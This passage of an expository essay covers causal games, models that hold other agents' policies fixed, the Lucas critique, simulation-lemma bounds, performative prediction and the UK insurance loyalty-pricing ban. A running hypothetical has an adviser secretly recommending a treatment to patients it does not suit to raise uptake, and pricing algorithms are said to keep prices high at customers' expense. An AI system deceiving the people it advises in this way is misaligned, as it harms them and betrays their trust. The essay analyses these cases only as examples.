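| Π<sub>W</sub> | Worker's rule about university | Θ<sub>T</sub>, Θ<sub>W</sub>, Π<sub>F</sub> |
| Π<sub>F</sub> | Firm's hiring rule | Θ<sub>T</sub>, Θ<sub>F</sub>, Π<sub>W</sub> |

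No arrow runs from the worker's payoffs to the firm's rule. The firm cares how workers behave, and once it knows their rule, it doesn't need to know why they chose it. Hammond and colleagues extend Koller and Milch's test to all mechanism variables to find out which arrows belong in the graph. One arrow looks odd, because the share of hard workers shouldn't matter to a worker who already knows their own temperament. It appears because a best response maximises the *average* payoff, and the average ignores situations that never arise. If no worker were lazy, any instruction for lazy workers would count as part of a best response. (The arrow disappears if agents must also choose well in situations that never arise.)

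The mechanised graph also needs an account of how agents choose, which Hammond and colleagues call a rationality relation. For each decision, it lists the rules the agent might adopt given the mechanisms that point into its rule. If agent *i* plays best responses, the permitted rules are

$$r_D = \underset{\hat\pi_D}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_{(\hat\pi_D,\,\pi_{-D})}\Big[\textstyle\sum U^i\Big],$$

where π<sub>−*D*</sub> stands for all the other decision rules. The relation can permit several rules at once, because an agent may be indifferent between them, but it must always permit at least one. When each agent makes one decision and plays a best response, the combinations that satisfy everyone's relation are the game's Nash equilibria, in which no agent could gain by changing only their own policy.

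Besides best response, a rationality relation can describe an agent who settles for anything close enough to the best, one who acts at random, or one who acts purely from habit. For pure habit, the relation permits the same single rule in all circumstances, so no arrows lead into that rule. A mechanised graph can therefore distinguish patients who weigh advice from patients who comply by habit, even though nobody could tell them apart from a record of behaviour. The two cases have the same variables and the same tables, but their graphs differ in the arrows that lead into the patients' rule.

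These arrows violate the standard assumption that a causal model's mechanisms are independent. Opening the tap changes the sprinkler's mechanism but not how grass responds to water. The usual method for predicting an intervention's effects relies on this independence when it replaces one factor in the product of probabilities and keeps the others. If the changed mechanism has an arrow into an agent's decision rule, that rule may change too, in which case the method fails. A fixed-policy model amounts to a mechanised graph in which no arrows point into the other agents' decision rules.

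### Solving the game before or after the change

The difference between post-policy and pre-policy interventions can now be put precisely. Write *R*(*M*) for the set of policy combinations that satisfy the rationality relations in a game *M*, and *M<sub>I</sub>* for the game after an intervention *I*. The possible probabilities of an outcome *x* after the intervention are

$$\text{post-policy: } \{\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(x_I) : \pi \in R(M)\} \qquad \text{pre-policy: } \{\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(x_I) : \pi \in R(M_I)\}.$$

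A post-policy intervention changes an ordinary variable in the graph, such as whether the worker attends university, after the original game is solved. A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable, such as the worker's *rule* about university, before the new game is solved, and its effects can spread along the arrows into other agents' rules.

Hammond and colleagues note that earlier work treated a change to a variable's probabilities and a change to its mechanism variable as interchangeable. This is essentially right for a single agent who doesn't forget relevant information, but with several agents the two changes can have very different effects.

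In a fixed-policy model, which has no arrows into the other agents' rules, both calculations give the post-policy answer.

### The job market in numbers

The job market example is a version of a signalling game that the economist Michael Spence introduced in 1973. A job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university lowers a hard-working worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2.

| Worker's temperament | Worker's payoff if hired (no degree / degree) | Worker's payoff if rejected (no degree / degree) | Firm's payoff (hires / rejects) |
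|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | 5 / 4 | 0 / −1 | 3 / −1 |
| Lazy | 5 / 3 | 0 / −2 | −2 / 0 |

If an applicant is hard-working with probability μ, the firm expects 3μ − 2(1 − μ) from hiring and −μ from rejecting. Hiring is therefore better whenever μ is above 1/3. Suppose that half of all workers are hard-working. Hammond and colleagues find three families of Nash equilibria:

- **Nobody studies.** The firm hires everybody without a degree, so workers get 5. It never meets a graduate, so its rule for graduates costs it nothing, and it may hire them with any probability *q*.
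- **Some study.** Lazy workers stay away from university and hard-working ones go half the time. The firm hires every graduate. Exactly a third of the applicants without a degree are hard-working, which leaves the firm indifferent, and it hires them with probability 4/5. Workers get 4 on average.
- **Everybody studies.** The firm hires all graduates, and would hire anyone without a degree with a probability *q* of at most 3/5. Any higher, and lazy workers would do better to skip university. Workers get 3.5 on average.

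Suppose someone forces a worker to attend university, regardless of temperament, and the firm doesn't know. Attending reduces the worker's expected utility by 1.5, the average across temperaments. In the "some study" and "everybody studies" equilibria, the firm hires graduates, so the worker expects 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. If nobody normally studies, the worker expects 5*q* − 1.5, where *q* is the probability that the firm hires a graduate. Hammond and colleagues report two answers, −3/2 and 7/2, which correspond to a firm that never hires graduates and one that always does. Values of *q* between 0 and 1 give expected utilities between these two.

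The pre-policy intervention is the public lottery for half of all workers. It makes μ equal to 1/2 with or without a degree, so the firm hires everyone. The worker expects a payoff of 5 − ½ × 1.5 = 4.25. Nobody could have found this number by observing the original game, because workers don't go to university at random in any of its equilibria.

Forced attendance and the lottery are different policies, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the firm's response. To isolate it, we can run the same lottery without telling the firm. In an "everybody studies" equilibrium where the firm hires only graduates (*q* = 0), half of the workers win a place and then a job, and the other half get neither. A worker's expected payoff is ½ × 5 − ½ × 1.5 = 1.75. If the firm knows about the lottery and adapts, the expected payoff is 4.25, so the firm's response adds 2.5.

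| Equilibrium before the change | Worker's payoff before | Forced university, firm unaware | Lottery, firm unaware | Lottery, firm aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody studies | 5 | −1.5 to 3.5 | 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Some study | 4 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Everybody studies | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.75 to 3.25 | 4.25 |

The patients' response ruined the adviser's plan, but here the response helps both sides. The firm expects a payoff of 0 from each applicant when the lottery is secret and it hires only graduates, but 0.5 when it knows about the lottery and hires everybody. A fixed-policy model can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

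The ranges in the table also show that even a fixed policy can be hard to identify from past behaviour. If everybody studies, the firm never meets an applicant without a degree, so its record doesn't show what it would do with one. The outcome of the secret lottery depends heavily on what the firm would do with such an applicant. Even though the firm's policy is fixed in this case, a modeller who had only watched it hire graduates would not know which policy to put in the model.

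### What if there are several answers?

The answer to a question about a causal game is a set, because the game may have several equilibria and the theory doesn't assume that the agents will reach a particular one. Hammond and colleagues suggest asking whether something holds in every equilibrium, looking for the best and worst cases, or assigning probabilities to the equilibria.

Even without knowing which equilibrium the job market starts from, we can say that the worker does at least as well under the public lottery as under the secret one. Compared with the present situation, a public lottery would lower the worker's payoff if nobody studies now and raise it in the other two families of equilibria.

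Observations can narrow the set of possible equilibria. If we learn that a worker chose to go to university, we can rule out the equilibria in which nobody studies, so the worker's expected payoff must be either 4 or 3.5. If we learn that the worker's rule is to go regardless of temperament, the expected payoff must be 3.5.

The public lottery has a single answer of 4.25 only on the assumption that the firm plays a best response. Suppose instead that the firm accepts any rule that earns within 0.5 of the best possible. Its old rule of hiring only graduates earns 0 and the best rule earns 0.5, so the firm may keep the old rule even after hearing about the lottery. Across all the rules the firm might accept, the worker could get anything from 1.75 to 4.25. To predict the result, a modeller therefore needs evidence about how much it takes to make an agent change, as well as knowing that the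 agent *can* respond.

Hammond and colleagues also assume that all agents know the probabilities and payoffs of their game. They note that one could relax this assumption, but the model would be more complicated. In the adviser example, this assumption means patients know that the treatment suits 30% of them. Patients who didn't know that figure could hear about the adviser's new policy and still not know whether to refuse.

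Solving for the agents' policies can also be hard. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, proves that finding a Nash equilibrium in a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) is PPAD-hard, which computer scientists take as strong evidence that no fast general method exists. Some MAIDs have no equilibrium if agents forget relevant information and must randomise separately at each decision. Fox concludes that the approach suits problems with few decisions and a roughly tree-shaped graph.

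### Changes that only some agents see

So far, either everybody has known about a change or nobody has, but in real cases often only some agents know. Fox observes that when one firm in a supply chain has to stop production, the effect on the whole chain depends on which other firms know about it and how the other firms adapt.

Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend the theory to changes that are visible to some agents and hidden from others. They build every intervention from four primitive ones:

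1. Change the table that governs an ordinary variable, or force it to a value.
2. Change a mechanism variable, including the way an agent chooses its decision rule.
3. Add a new ordinary variable.
4. Remove an ordinary variable.

(The first is convenient but not necessary, since a removal followed by an addition has the same effect.) Their first theorem states that this list is sound, meaning that each primitive is a causal intervention, and complete, meaning that any causal intervention is some combination of the primitives. The proof of completeness turns one game into another by adding all the variables of the new game, removing all those of the old one, and attaching the new rationality relations. The theorem therefore guarantees that the four operations are enough, but not that any particular change has a short description.

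A second theorem deals with who sees what. Let *I<sup>i</sup>* be the set of changes visible to agent *i*. Mishra and colleagues prove that one can always arrange the primitive interventions into an ordered series of sets, *P*₀, *P*₁ and so on, such that each agent's view of the game appears at some stage *j*:

$$I^i(M) = (P_j \circ P_{j-1} \circ \dots \circ P_0)(M).$$

The symbol ∘ means the changes apply one after another, starting with *P*₀. If two agents see unrelated changes, the series can apply the changes the first agent sees, undo them, and then apply those the second agent sees. At each stage, an algorithm solves the current game, freezes the policies of the agents who will see no further changes, and applies the next set of changes. An agent who sees no changes gets the post-policy treatment, and one who sees them all gets the pre-policy treatment.

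When only some patients know the adviser's policy, predicted uptake falls between the secret and public cases. Suppose the adviser starts recommending the treatment to everybody and a share *k* of patients hear about the new policy. Those patients decline and the rest accept, so uptake is 1 − *k*. The adviser's payoff under the honest policy was 0.3 per patient, so the new policy is better for the adviser as long as fewer than 70% of patients know about it, a threshold that doesn't appear in either the secret or the public version.

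Mishra and colleagues use the Prisoner's Dilemma to show that partly visible changes can backfire. Alice and Bob each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each spends one year in jail, and if both defect, each spends two. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other spends five years in jail. Defecting is always better for the individual, so both defect and serve four years between them.

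Now suppose someone changes the terms so that both go free if both cooperate, but tells only Alice. In the game Alice sees, mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, as is mutual defection. Bob still sees the old game and defects. If Alice is equally likely to play her part in either equilibrium, their expected combined sentence is 4.5 years, half a year more than before the change. The result would be the same if the new terms were a lie told only to Alice. The formalism represents such a lie by applying the change before Alice chooses her policy and reversing it before Bob chooses his.

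In this method, each agent solves the game as it appears at their own stage, as though everyone else saw the same game. This suits people who don't realise that others know more or less than they do. It is less suitable for patients who suspect, but aren't sure, that the adviser has changed its policy. To represent that suspicion, a modeller would have to add the uncertainty to the game as another variable.

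Interventions can also change which agents need to know about each other. If someone forces all workers to go to university and the firm knows it, the worker's rule no longer affects anything, which removes the arrow from that rule to the firm's. Hiding degrees from the firm also removes it. Mishra and colleagues give a graphical condition for such side effects that a designer can use to check whether revealing or hiding information would create or remove a reason for an agent to respond.

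### Asking what would have happened

Questions about a past decision require still more assumptions. Suppose a firm hires half of all graduates and half of all other applicants, and it has just rejected a graduate. Would it have hired the same person without a degree? If the firm tosses one coin per applicant and hires on heads, it would not have. If it tosses separate coins for the cases with and without a degree, the chance is one half. If it tosses one coin and hires graduates on heads and others on tails, it would have. All three methods produce the same hiring rule and the same statistics, so knowing the rule isn't enough to answer the question.

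Hammond and colleagues use *structural* causal games, which put all randomness into separate background variables that determine everything else. When nothing is known about how an agent randomises, they assume a fresh, independent draw for each rule and each situation, as if the agent flipped a separate coin each time.

If agents would have known about the imagined change, a modeller must also decide how much of their actual behaviour to carry over into the imagined world. Hammond and colleagues mostly recalculate every policy from scratch. This is simple but can throw away evidence, since an observation may have revealed the policy of an agent the change would not have affected. Their alternative keeps as many of the actual policies as the change allows. The two approaches can give different results when a game has several equilibria, because recalculating every policy allows the agents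 to settle on a different one.

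## How far off are the predictions once the others adapt?

### The Lucas critique

Economists ran into this problem when governments began to choose policies with statistical models of the whole economy. In 1976, Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that such models could forecast the next few quarters well and still reveal nothing about what a different policy would do. The models had roughly the form

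$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t),$$

where *y<sub>t</sub>* is the state of the economy, *x<sub>t</sub>* contains the things a government controls, such as tax rates, and ε<sub>*t*</sub> is chance. The numbers in θ (theta) come from past data. One of them might be the share of an extra pound of income that households spend. To compare policies, a modeller kept θ and tried different values of *x*.

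But θ describes behaviour that households and firms had chosen based on the policies they expected. Lucas therefore replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ (lambda) describes the government's policy rule. A change in the rule alters *x* directly and also alters θ. The λ in θ(λ) plays much the same role as the superscript π in the responsive model, which shows that the other agents' rule depends on the planner's. Better data would not solve this, because even the true θ under the old policy would be wrong for the new one.

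The best-known example is the Phillips curve, a statistical relation in which higher inflation goes with lower unemployment and higher output. Many models of the time implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. In Lucas's account, sellers produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because they mistake part of the general rise for extra demand for their own goods. Suppose output exceeds its trend by half of any unexpected inflation, and sellers expect 2% inflation because that has been the average. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend. A model fitted to data from this period predicts that holding inflation at 4% will keep output 1% above trend. Once sellers expect 4%, output returns to trend, so the prediction is 1% too high.

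Lucas also estimated how large such errors could be. Earlier economists had measured the effect of a US tax credit for investment as if firms believed it would be permanent. But a credit that may soon disappear gives firms a reason to buy machines now. Lucas calculated that a frequent but always temporary credit could have about seven times the immediate effect of a permanent one. For a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts for one, the effect was about 4.5 times as large. Ignoring expectations can therefore make a modeller underestimate a policy's effect as well as overestimate it.

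People sometimes adapt too quickly for the old model to be useful even in the short run. Lucas gives the example of an income tax surcharge that everyone knows is temporary, which immediately changes how much of their income people spend. He also thought the response to a clearly announced rule was easier to forecast than the response to a series of unexplained decisions, because people can adapt systematically only to a policy they understand. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast the response of citizens "must take the latter into their confidence".

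None of this determines how wrong a particular model will be. Keynesian economists later tested how much policy changes had altered behaviour in the 1970s, and questioned whether the critique explained that decade's combination of high inflation and high unemployment.

### A worst-case bound

If we know how much the other agents' behaviour will change, we can put an upper bound on the resulting error. Let δ (delta) be the most that the probability of any action or set of actions changes in any situation, a measure called total variation. If a driver who made room 80% of the time now does so 79% of the time, δ is 0.01. If the planner's reward at each step lies between 0 and *R* and the discount factor is γ, a policy's long-run value lies between 0 and *R*/(1 − γ).

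Take one policy of the planner's and compare its value in the fixed-policy model with its value after the others have adapted. Let *D* be the largest difference between the two from any starting state. It has three sources:

- The expected reward at the present step changes by at most δ*R*.
- The probabilities of the next state change by at most δ. Since no state is worth more than *R*/(1 − γ), this contributes at most γδ*R*/(1 − γ).
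- From the next state onwards, the two values again differ by at most *D*, which discounting reduces to γ*D*.

Adding these together gives

$$D \le \delta R + \frac{\gamma\delta R}{1-\gamma} + \gamma D = \frac{\delta R}{1-\gamma} + \gamma D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D \le \frac{\delta R}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This is a case of a standard result, the simulation lemma. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the lemma for errors in a model's rewards and transition probabilities, whatever causes the errors.

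The further ahead a planner looks, the smaller the change in the others' behaviour that makes the bound useless. Once δ is greater than 1 − γ, the bound exceeds the whole range of possible values. With γ = 0.99, which corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead, a 1% change in the others' behaviour is enough to make the bound useless.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the standard bound is too pessimistic. It lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, until the misplaced shares add up to more than 100%. Their corrected version gives the exact worst case, which in the present notation is

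$$D \le \frac{\delta R}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)}.$$

The table gives both bounds as a share of the whole range of values.

| Change in others' behaviour (δ) | Simple bound, γ = 0.9 | Exact worst case, γ = 0.9 | Simple bound, γ = 0.99 | Exact worst case, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 100% | 50% |
| 5% | 50% | 34% | 500% | 84% |

A 1% change in behaviour can cut the value by about half. Suppose a regular customer brings a shop £1 a day and never leaves. With γ = 0.99, the customer is worth £100. If the customer now has a 1% chance each day of leaving for good before buying anything, that falls to £49.75. A customer who skips 1% of days at random but always comes back is still worth £99. The daily change in behaviour is 1% in both cases, so most of the difference in value comes from whether its effects are permanent.

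Lobel and Parr also point out that a planner who picks the best policy according to a wrong model loses at most twice the error in value. When other agents respond to the planner, this bound holds if δ is at least as large as the biggest change that any of the compared policies would cause.

The planner usually can't determine δ from its record. For patients who weigh the adviser's recommendations, δ stays at 0 until the adviser openly recommends the treatment to about 43% of the people it doesn't suit, and then jumps to 1. The bound holds throughout, but nobody could have used it to predict the collapse in uptake without knowing what patients stood to lose.

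### Small errors that matter and large ones that don't

A planner mostly needs to know which policy is better, and the size of a prediction error is a poor guide to whether the planner will pick the right one. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this with two small constructions.

In the first construction, each of two actions can lead to a prize. Action A wins it with probability 1/2. Action B wins it with probability 1/2 − ε/2, but the model predicts 1/2 + ε/2. The model's error is ε, which can be as small as we like, yet it ranks the actions in the wrong order. In the second construction, the next state has two features, and only one affects the reward. The model always predicts the other feature wrongly but is right about the one that matters. Its total variation error is therefore 1, the largest possible, yet it gives the correct value for every policy.

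In the first result, the planner gives up only ε/2 of the prize by choosing B. A tiny error can change a single decision only when the options are nearly tied. The loss can grow large if the planner repeats the choice many times or if the choice has lasting effects, as with the customer who leaves for good.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a planner should compare the predicted advantage of a change with the possible error in that comparison. Write *Ĵ* for a policy's value in the model, *J* for its true value, and *e* for a bound on the difference. Then

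$$J(\text{new}) - J(\text{old}) \;\ge\; \hat J(\text{new}) - \hat J(\text{old}) - e(\text{new}) - e(\text{old}).$$

If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy is better even in the worst case. The bound *e* can be much smaller than the simple one above because it averages errors over the situations the policy leads to and weights them by how much the next state matters.

They tested a rule of this kind on language models that call software tools. Averaged over three benchmarks, a small Llama model succeeded on 63% of tasks without a world model, 51% when it always followed one, and 92% when it followed one only if the world model passed such a check. But the check uses earlier cases to estimate how large errors tend to be, and the guarantee requires new cases to resemble them. Other agents who adapt to the new policy break that requirement, so the method would also need evidence about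 how they respond.

### Predictions that change what they predict

In the machine-learning literature, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) made the dependence itself measurable in *Performative Prediction*. They consider a predictive model with parameters θ whose use changes the population it makes predictions about. The data then come from a distribution *D*(θ) that depends on the model in use. The response is "ε-sensitive" if

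$$W_1\big(D(\theta), D(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert \quad\text{for all } \theta, \theta'.$$

The left side is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. The condition means that any change to the model shifts the population by at most ε times the size of that change.

A common way to deal with a changing population is to retrain on fresh data. Each round amounts to using a fixed-policy model, because it fits the best predictor for the population as it was under the last one. The main theorem gives conditions under which repeating this works. The loss, which measures how bad a prediction is, must be strongly convex in θ with constant *m*, meaning that it curves upwards at least that steeply around its minimum. Its gradient must also change no faster than a constant β (beta)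 allows as the parameters or the data change. If

$$\varepsilon < \frac{m}{\beta},$$

repeated retraining converges to a single stable point, a model that is the best predictor for the population its own use produces. The distance to it shrinks at each round by at least the factor εβ/*m*. If ε is m/β or more, retraining can fail to converge.

For example, suppose an app forecasts the travel time on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast is long. The actual time in minutes is 40 minus half the forecast. With half the squared error as the loss, *m* and β are both 1, and ε is 0.5. If the app first forecasts 40 minutes, the road takes 20. The app then forecasts 20 and the road takes 30, so it forecasts 30 and the road takes 25. The error halves each time, and the forecast settles at about 26.7, which matches the actual time. If drivers respond more strongly, so that the actual time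 is 40 minus 1.2 times the forecast, a first forecast of 20 leads to successive actual times of 16, 20.8 and 15.0, and the swings keep growing.

The theorem is encouraging for planners who can tolerate some early mistakes and whose counterparts respond only mildly. But a stable model predicts well only under the conditions its use produces, and using another model might have produced better ones. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models are close to the best ones when ε is small, provided the loss is also not too sensitive to the data. The adviser's patients don't satisfy the theorem's condition for any ε, because an arbitrarily small step past the 43% mark drops uptake from 60% to zero. Trivedi and colleagues add that AI systems usually face a harder problem, because they take sequences of actions among several agents who each respond strategically.

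### A ban on charging loyal customers more

British home insurers used to attract new customers with low prices and then charge them more at each renewal. The industry's regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), proposed to ban the practice. Hammond and colleagues use the case to show how a causal game could help a regulator predict the effects of such a ban.

Their model has two insurers and a customer who already has a policy with one of them. The numbers come mostly from market data for 2013 to 2018:

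- It costs an insurer £206 to provide a policy, which is worth £296 to the customer.
- 72% of customers are "savvy" and will switch insurers if it saves them more than the £38 that switching costs in time and trouble.
- The other 28% are "inert" and never switch.
- 60% of customers start with the first insurer and 40% with the second.

Before the ban, competition drives the price for new customers down to insurers' cost, £206. Switching costs a savvy customer a total of 206 + 38 = £244, so the current insurer can charge £244 at renewal without losing anybody. Every customer therefore gets a utility of 296 − 244 = 52, whether or not they switch.

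The ban makes the insurers' old pricing rule illegal, and "hold the policy fixed" doesn't determine which of the rule's two prices a fixed-policy model should keep. If the model keeps the new-customer price of £206 and applies it to renewals too, nobody needs to switch and customer utility rises to 296 − 206 = 90. If it keeps the renewal price of £244 and raises the new-customer price to match, utility stays at 52.

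Hammond and colleagues instead treat the ban as a pre-policy intervention. In their solution, the first insurer charges everybody £288 and the second charges everybody £250. The second insurer's customers stay and get 296 − 250 = 46. The first insurer's customers all get 296 − 288 = 8, because the inert ones pay £288 and the savvy ones bear a cost of £288 whether they stay or switch. The average is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 46 = 23.2. (The paper reports 23.12, presumably because it rounds the prices.) The ban has made customers worse off because the insurers gain more by exploiting inert customers than by competing for savvy ones.

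| Situation | Price for new customers | Price at renewal | Average customer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | £206 | £244 | 52 |
| Ban, price for new customers held fixed | £206 | £206 | 90 |
| Ban, insurers respond | £288 or £250 | £288 or £250 | 23.12 |
| Ban and no switching costs, insurers respond | £224 | £224 | 72 |

The FCA had expected less switching, higher prices for customers who switch, lower prices for those who renew and a gain for customers overall. In the model, the first two happen, but renewal prices do not fall and customers do not gain overall. All four expectations hold if the regulator also removes the cost of switching, which raises utility to 72.

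The exact prices after the ban warrant some caution because, on these inputs, £288 and £250 don't appear to be best responses to each other. If the first insurer's savvy customers stay, the second could charge £249, win them over and roughly double its profit. If they leave, the first could keep them by charging £287. One of the insurers would also gain by undercutting the £224 price by a pound.

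But the prediction of £90 is too high whatever the exact prices. Either insurer can always charge £295 and sell only to its inert customers. This option guarantees the insurers a combined average profit of 0.28 × (£295 − £206), or about £25 per customer in the market. Each policy creates at most £90 of benefit for customers and insurers to share, so customers can't average more than about £65 in any equilibrium. The fixed-policy model is therefore too optimistic by at least £25. It is less certain whether the ban leaves customers worse off than before, because that depends on the exact prices.

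### What happened after the ban

The ban took effect in January 2022 for home and motor insurance. Before the ban, for a typical level of risk, new motor customers paid an average of £285, while those who had stayed for more than five years paid £370, according to the FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies Technical Annex* (2025). The regulator forecast that the ban would save customers £4.2 billion over ten years, including £2.5 billion on motor insurance.

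Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, compared this forecast with data on millions of policies sold between 2019 and early 2024. In home insurance, existing customers had paid £95.38 more than new ones on average. After the ban they paid £49.17 more. The gap narrowed almost entirely because new customers paid more:

| Average home insurance price | 2019–2021 | 2022 to early 2024 |
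|---|---|---|
| New customers | £176.64 | £222.36 |
| Existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Difference | £95.38 | £49.17 |

These are raw averages from a period of high inflation. Insurers' expected costs per policy also rose, so existing customers' prices might have risen without the ban. Because the ban applied to every insurer at once, Chan and colleagues could not compare affected insurers with unaffected ones. To isolate the ban's effect, they instead compared groups of policies on which insurers had raised prices steeply at renewal with groups on which they had raised them less or not at all.

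By this method, the ban lowered motor prices by an average of £6.63 per policy. Over ten years that would save customers around £1.6 billion, within a range of £163 million to £3.0 billion. In home insurance, the evaluation found no statistically significant effect on prices. Chan and colleagues warn that this does not show the ban left home customers worse off. The effect may have been too small for the method to detect, or other changes in the market may have outweighed it.

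The comparison itself holds some behaviour fixed, because it uses the less affected policies to estimate what would have happened to the others without the ban. But all these insurers compete with one another. If an insurer that had never raised prices at renewal started charging new customers more because its rivals had stopped offering cheap deals, the comparison would not count that increase as an effect of the ban, even though it would be one.

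The evidence supports the main qualitative point, since insurers changed their prices for new customers and a model that kept those prices fixed would have been badly wrong. The evidence doesn't confirm the causal game's forecast that customers would lose. The game predicted higher renewal prices in home insurance, but average renewal prices stayed flat. The FCA also required insurers to make it easier to cancel automatic renewal, so the real intervention was somewhere between the two that Hammond and colleagues modelled.

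The FCA allowed for adaptation in its £4.2 billion forecast, and its central estimates were still too high. It had expected insurers to stop offering very low prices to new customers, and had said that it was hard to predict how competition and switching would change. The shortfall therefore doesn't show what happens when a regulator ignores adaptation.

### When the fixed model does better

Modelling the other agents as rational decision-makers can go wrong too. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) showed this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and score points together by delivering soups. Programs for such games usually train by self-play, practising with copies of themselves, so they learn to expect a partner as skilled as they are. The researchers also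 trained programs with a fixed model of a human partner, built by imitating recorded games between people.

Programs trained by self-play did very well with each other and much worse with people. Two programs that have practised together may, for instance, settle on a convention about which way to walk round a counter, and a person who doesn't know it will keep getting in the way. Programs trained with the fixed human model scored higher overall with real human partners, even though that model was imperfect and never adapted.

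The bound above helps explain the result. People probably behaved somewhat differently with the program than they had with each other, but the recordings still predicted their behavior better than the assumption of an ideal partner did. People also shared a goal with the program, so unlike the adviser's patients and the home insurers, they had no reason to adapt in ways that worked against it.

More recent work points the same way. The Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained in 2025 also started from a fixed imitation of human play, and it helped real people. In a simulated pursuit game, *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (2026) measures what a planner can recover when the other agent's policy has changed. Two attackers try to get a key past a defender, who doesn't know which of them is carrying it. The defender's policy then changes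 in how far it relies on its guess about the carrier. The method calculates how the attackers' best policy varies with this reliance and adjusts the old policy accordingly:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} \approx \theta_{\text{old}} + S\,\Delta\kappa,$$

where θ now stands for the attackers' policy, Δκ is the change in the defender's behaviour and *S* is the sensitivity of the best policy to it. Across six such changes, the adjustment raised the average return by between 0.21 and 0.66 before any retraining, compared with using the old policy unchanged. Even the old policy was a better starting point than training from scratch, at least within the limited training time.

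A fixed-policy model can therefore remain useful after the other agent changes, especially if the planner can correct it. But in these experiments the planner knew how much the defender had changed, and the defender had not changed in response to the planner. The adviser, by contrast, would have needed to predict how the patients would change before causing that change.

### Systems trained on a world that does not respond

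Trivedi and colleagues argue that the dominant way of building AI systems makes this mistake at every stage. Developers train a model on a fixed body of text, refine it against a frozen reward model, and measure progress on benchmarks that don't change as the model improves. But once the system is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to it. Their argument concerns where this will lead as systems become more capable, and they don't measure the size of the effect.

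Its central claim is that optimising alone in a world of adaptive agents is "self-undermining", because exploiting other people's habits gives them a reason to change. Formally, a system reaches this point when a small change to its policy that improves its performance on past data makes its performance in actual use worse. The effect of such a change has two parts:

$$\frac{dJ_{\text{deploy}}}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J_{\text{deploy}}}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{others fixed}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \frac{\partial J_{\text{deploy}}}{\partial \pi_j}\,\frac{d\pi_j}{d\theta}}_{\text{others adapt}}.$$

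Here *J*<sub>deploy</sub> is performance in use, θ describes the system's policy, and π<sub>*j*</sub> is the policy of another agent *j*. A fixed-policy model contains only the first part.

In a variant of the adviser example, the two parts work against each other. The adviser again recommends the treatment to everybody it suits and to a share *q* of those it doesn't, but patients now differ in how much unreliable advice they will tolerate, so the share who follow the advice is 1 − *q*. Uptake predicted from the past record, in which everybody followed the advice, is 0.3 + 0.7*q*. Real uptake is (0.3 + 0.7*q*)(1 − *q*). Both rise with *q* at first, but real uptake peaks at about 0.36 when *q* is 2/7. Beyond that point, raising *q* still increases predicted uptake but reduces real uptake, until at *q* = 1 nobody takes the treatment, although the prediction is that everybody will.

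Trivedi and colleagues prove that this happens under certain conditions. The other agents must play best responses that vary smoothly with the system's policy, their adaptation must harm the system's performance, and that harm must outweigh the direct gain. The last two conditions already assume most of the conclusion, so the proof mainly clarifies what one would have to show about a real case. Those two conditions did not hold for the public lottery in the job market, where the firm's response helped both sides, and there is little sign of them in Overcooked.

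Some of the paper's evidence also fits these conditions poorly. It cites research in which habitual users of satellite navigation form weaker mental maps of their surroundings. This is an adaptation and may be bad for the users, but it makes them rely on the system more, which need not lower the system's measured performance. Another of the paper's examples is pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. Here too, the adaptation may benefit the firms that use the algorithms, at their customers' expense.

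Trivedi and colleagues address the objection that current AI has not caused any catastrophic failure of coordination. They reply that recommendation systems have already increased political polarisation, and that waiting for undeniable harm would make correction very difficult. They propose testing systems among other agents who adapt to them. Anyone running such a test has to specify how those agents learn and how deeply they reason about the system, and a poor choice could mislead developers as badly as assuming an ideal partner did in Overcooked.

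Trivedi and colleagues doubt that developers can, in general, avoid these problems by training a system to predict how others will adapt. A new system creates situations that no past data cover, people may respond to the prediction itself, and the number of possible combinations of responses is enormous. These are reasons to expect errors, but an imperfect prediction can still be better than assuming that nobody will respond. They also argue that people in an open society must be able to contest decisions that seriously affect them, and even a perfect forecast of their responses would not give them that opportunity.

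## Can a model with fixed policies represent consent?

In three hypothetical towns, patients always receive a treatment when an adviser recommends it. In the first, the adviser is honest, and patients accept because the treatment suits them. In the second, the adviser has secretly begun to recommend the treatment to everybody, and patients still accept. In the third, orderlies strap patients to a bed and treat them without asking. A model that averages over the patients' decisions assigns treatment after a recommendation a probability of 1 in all three towns.

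That number is correct each time, so better forecasting would not help. But only the patients in the first town clearly consented. To tell the towns apart, a model would need to represent whatever makes consent valid.

### What makes consent valid?

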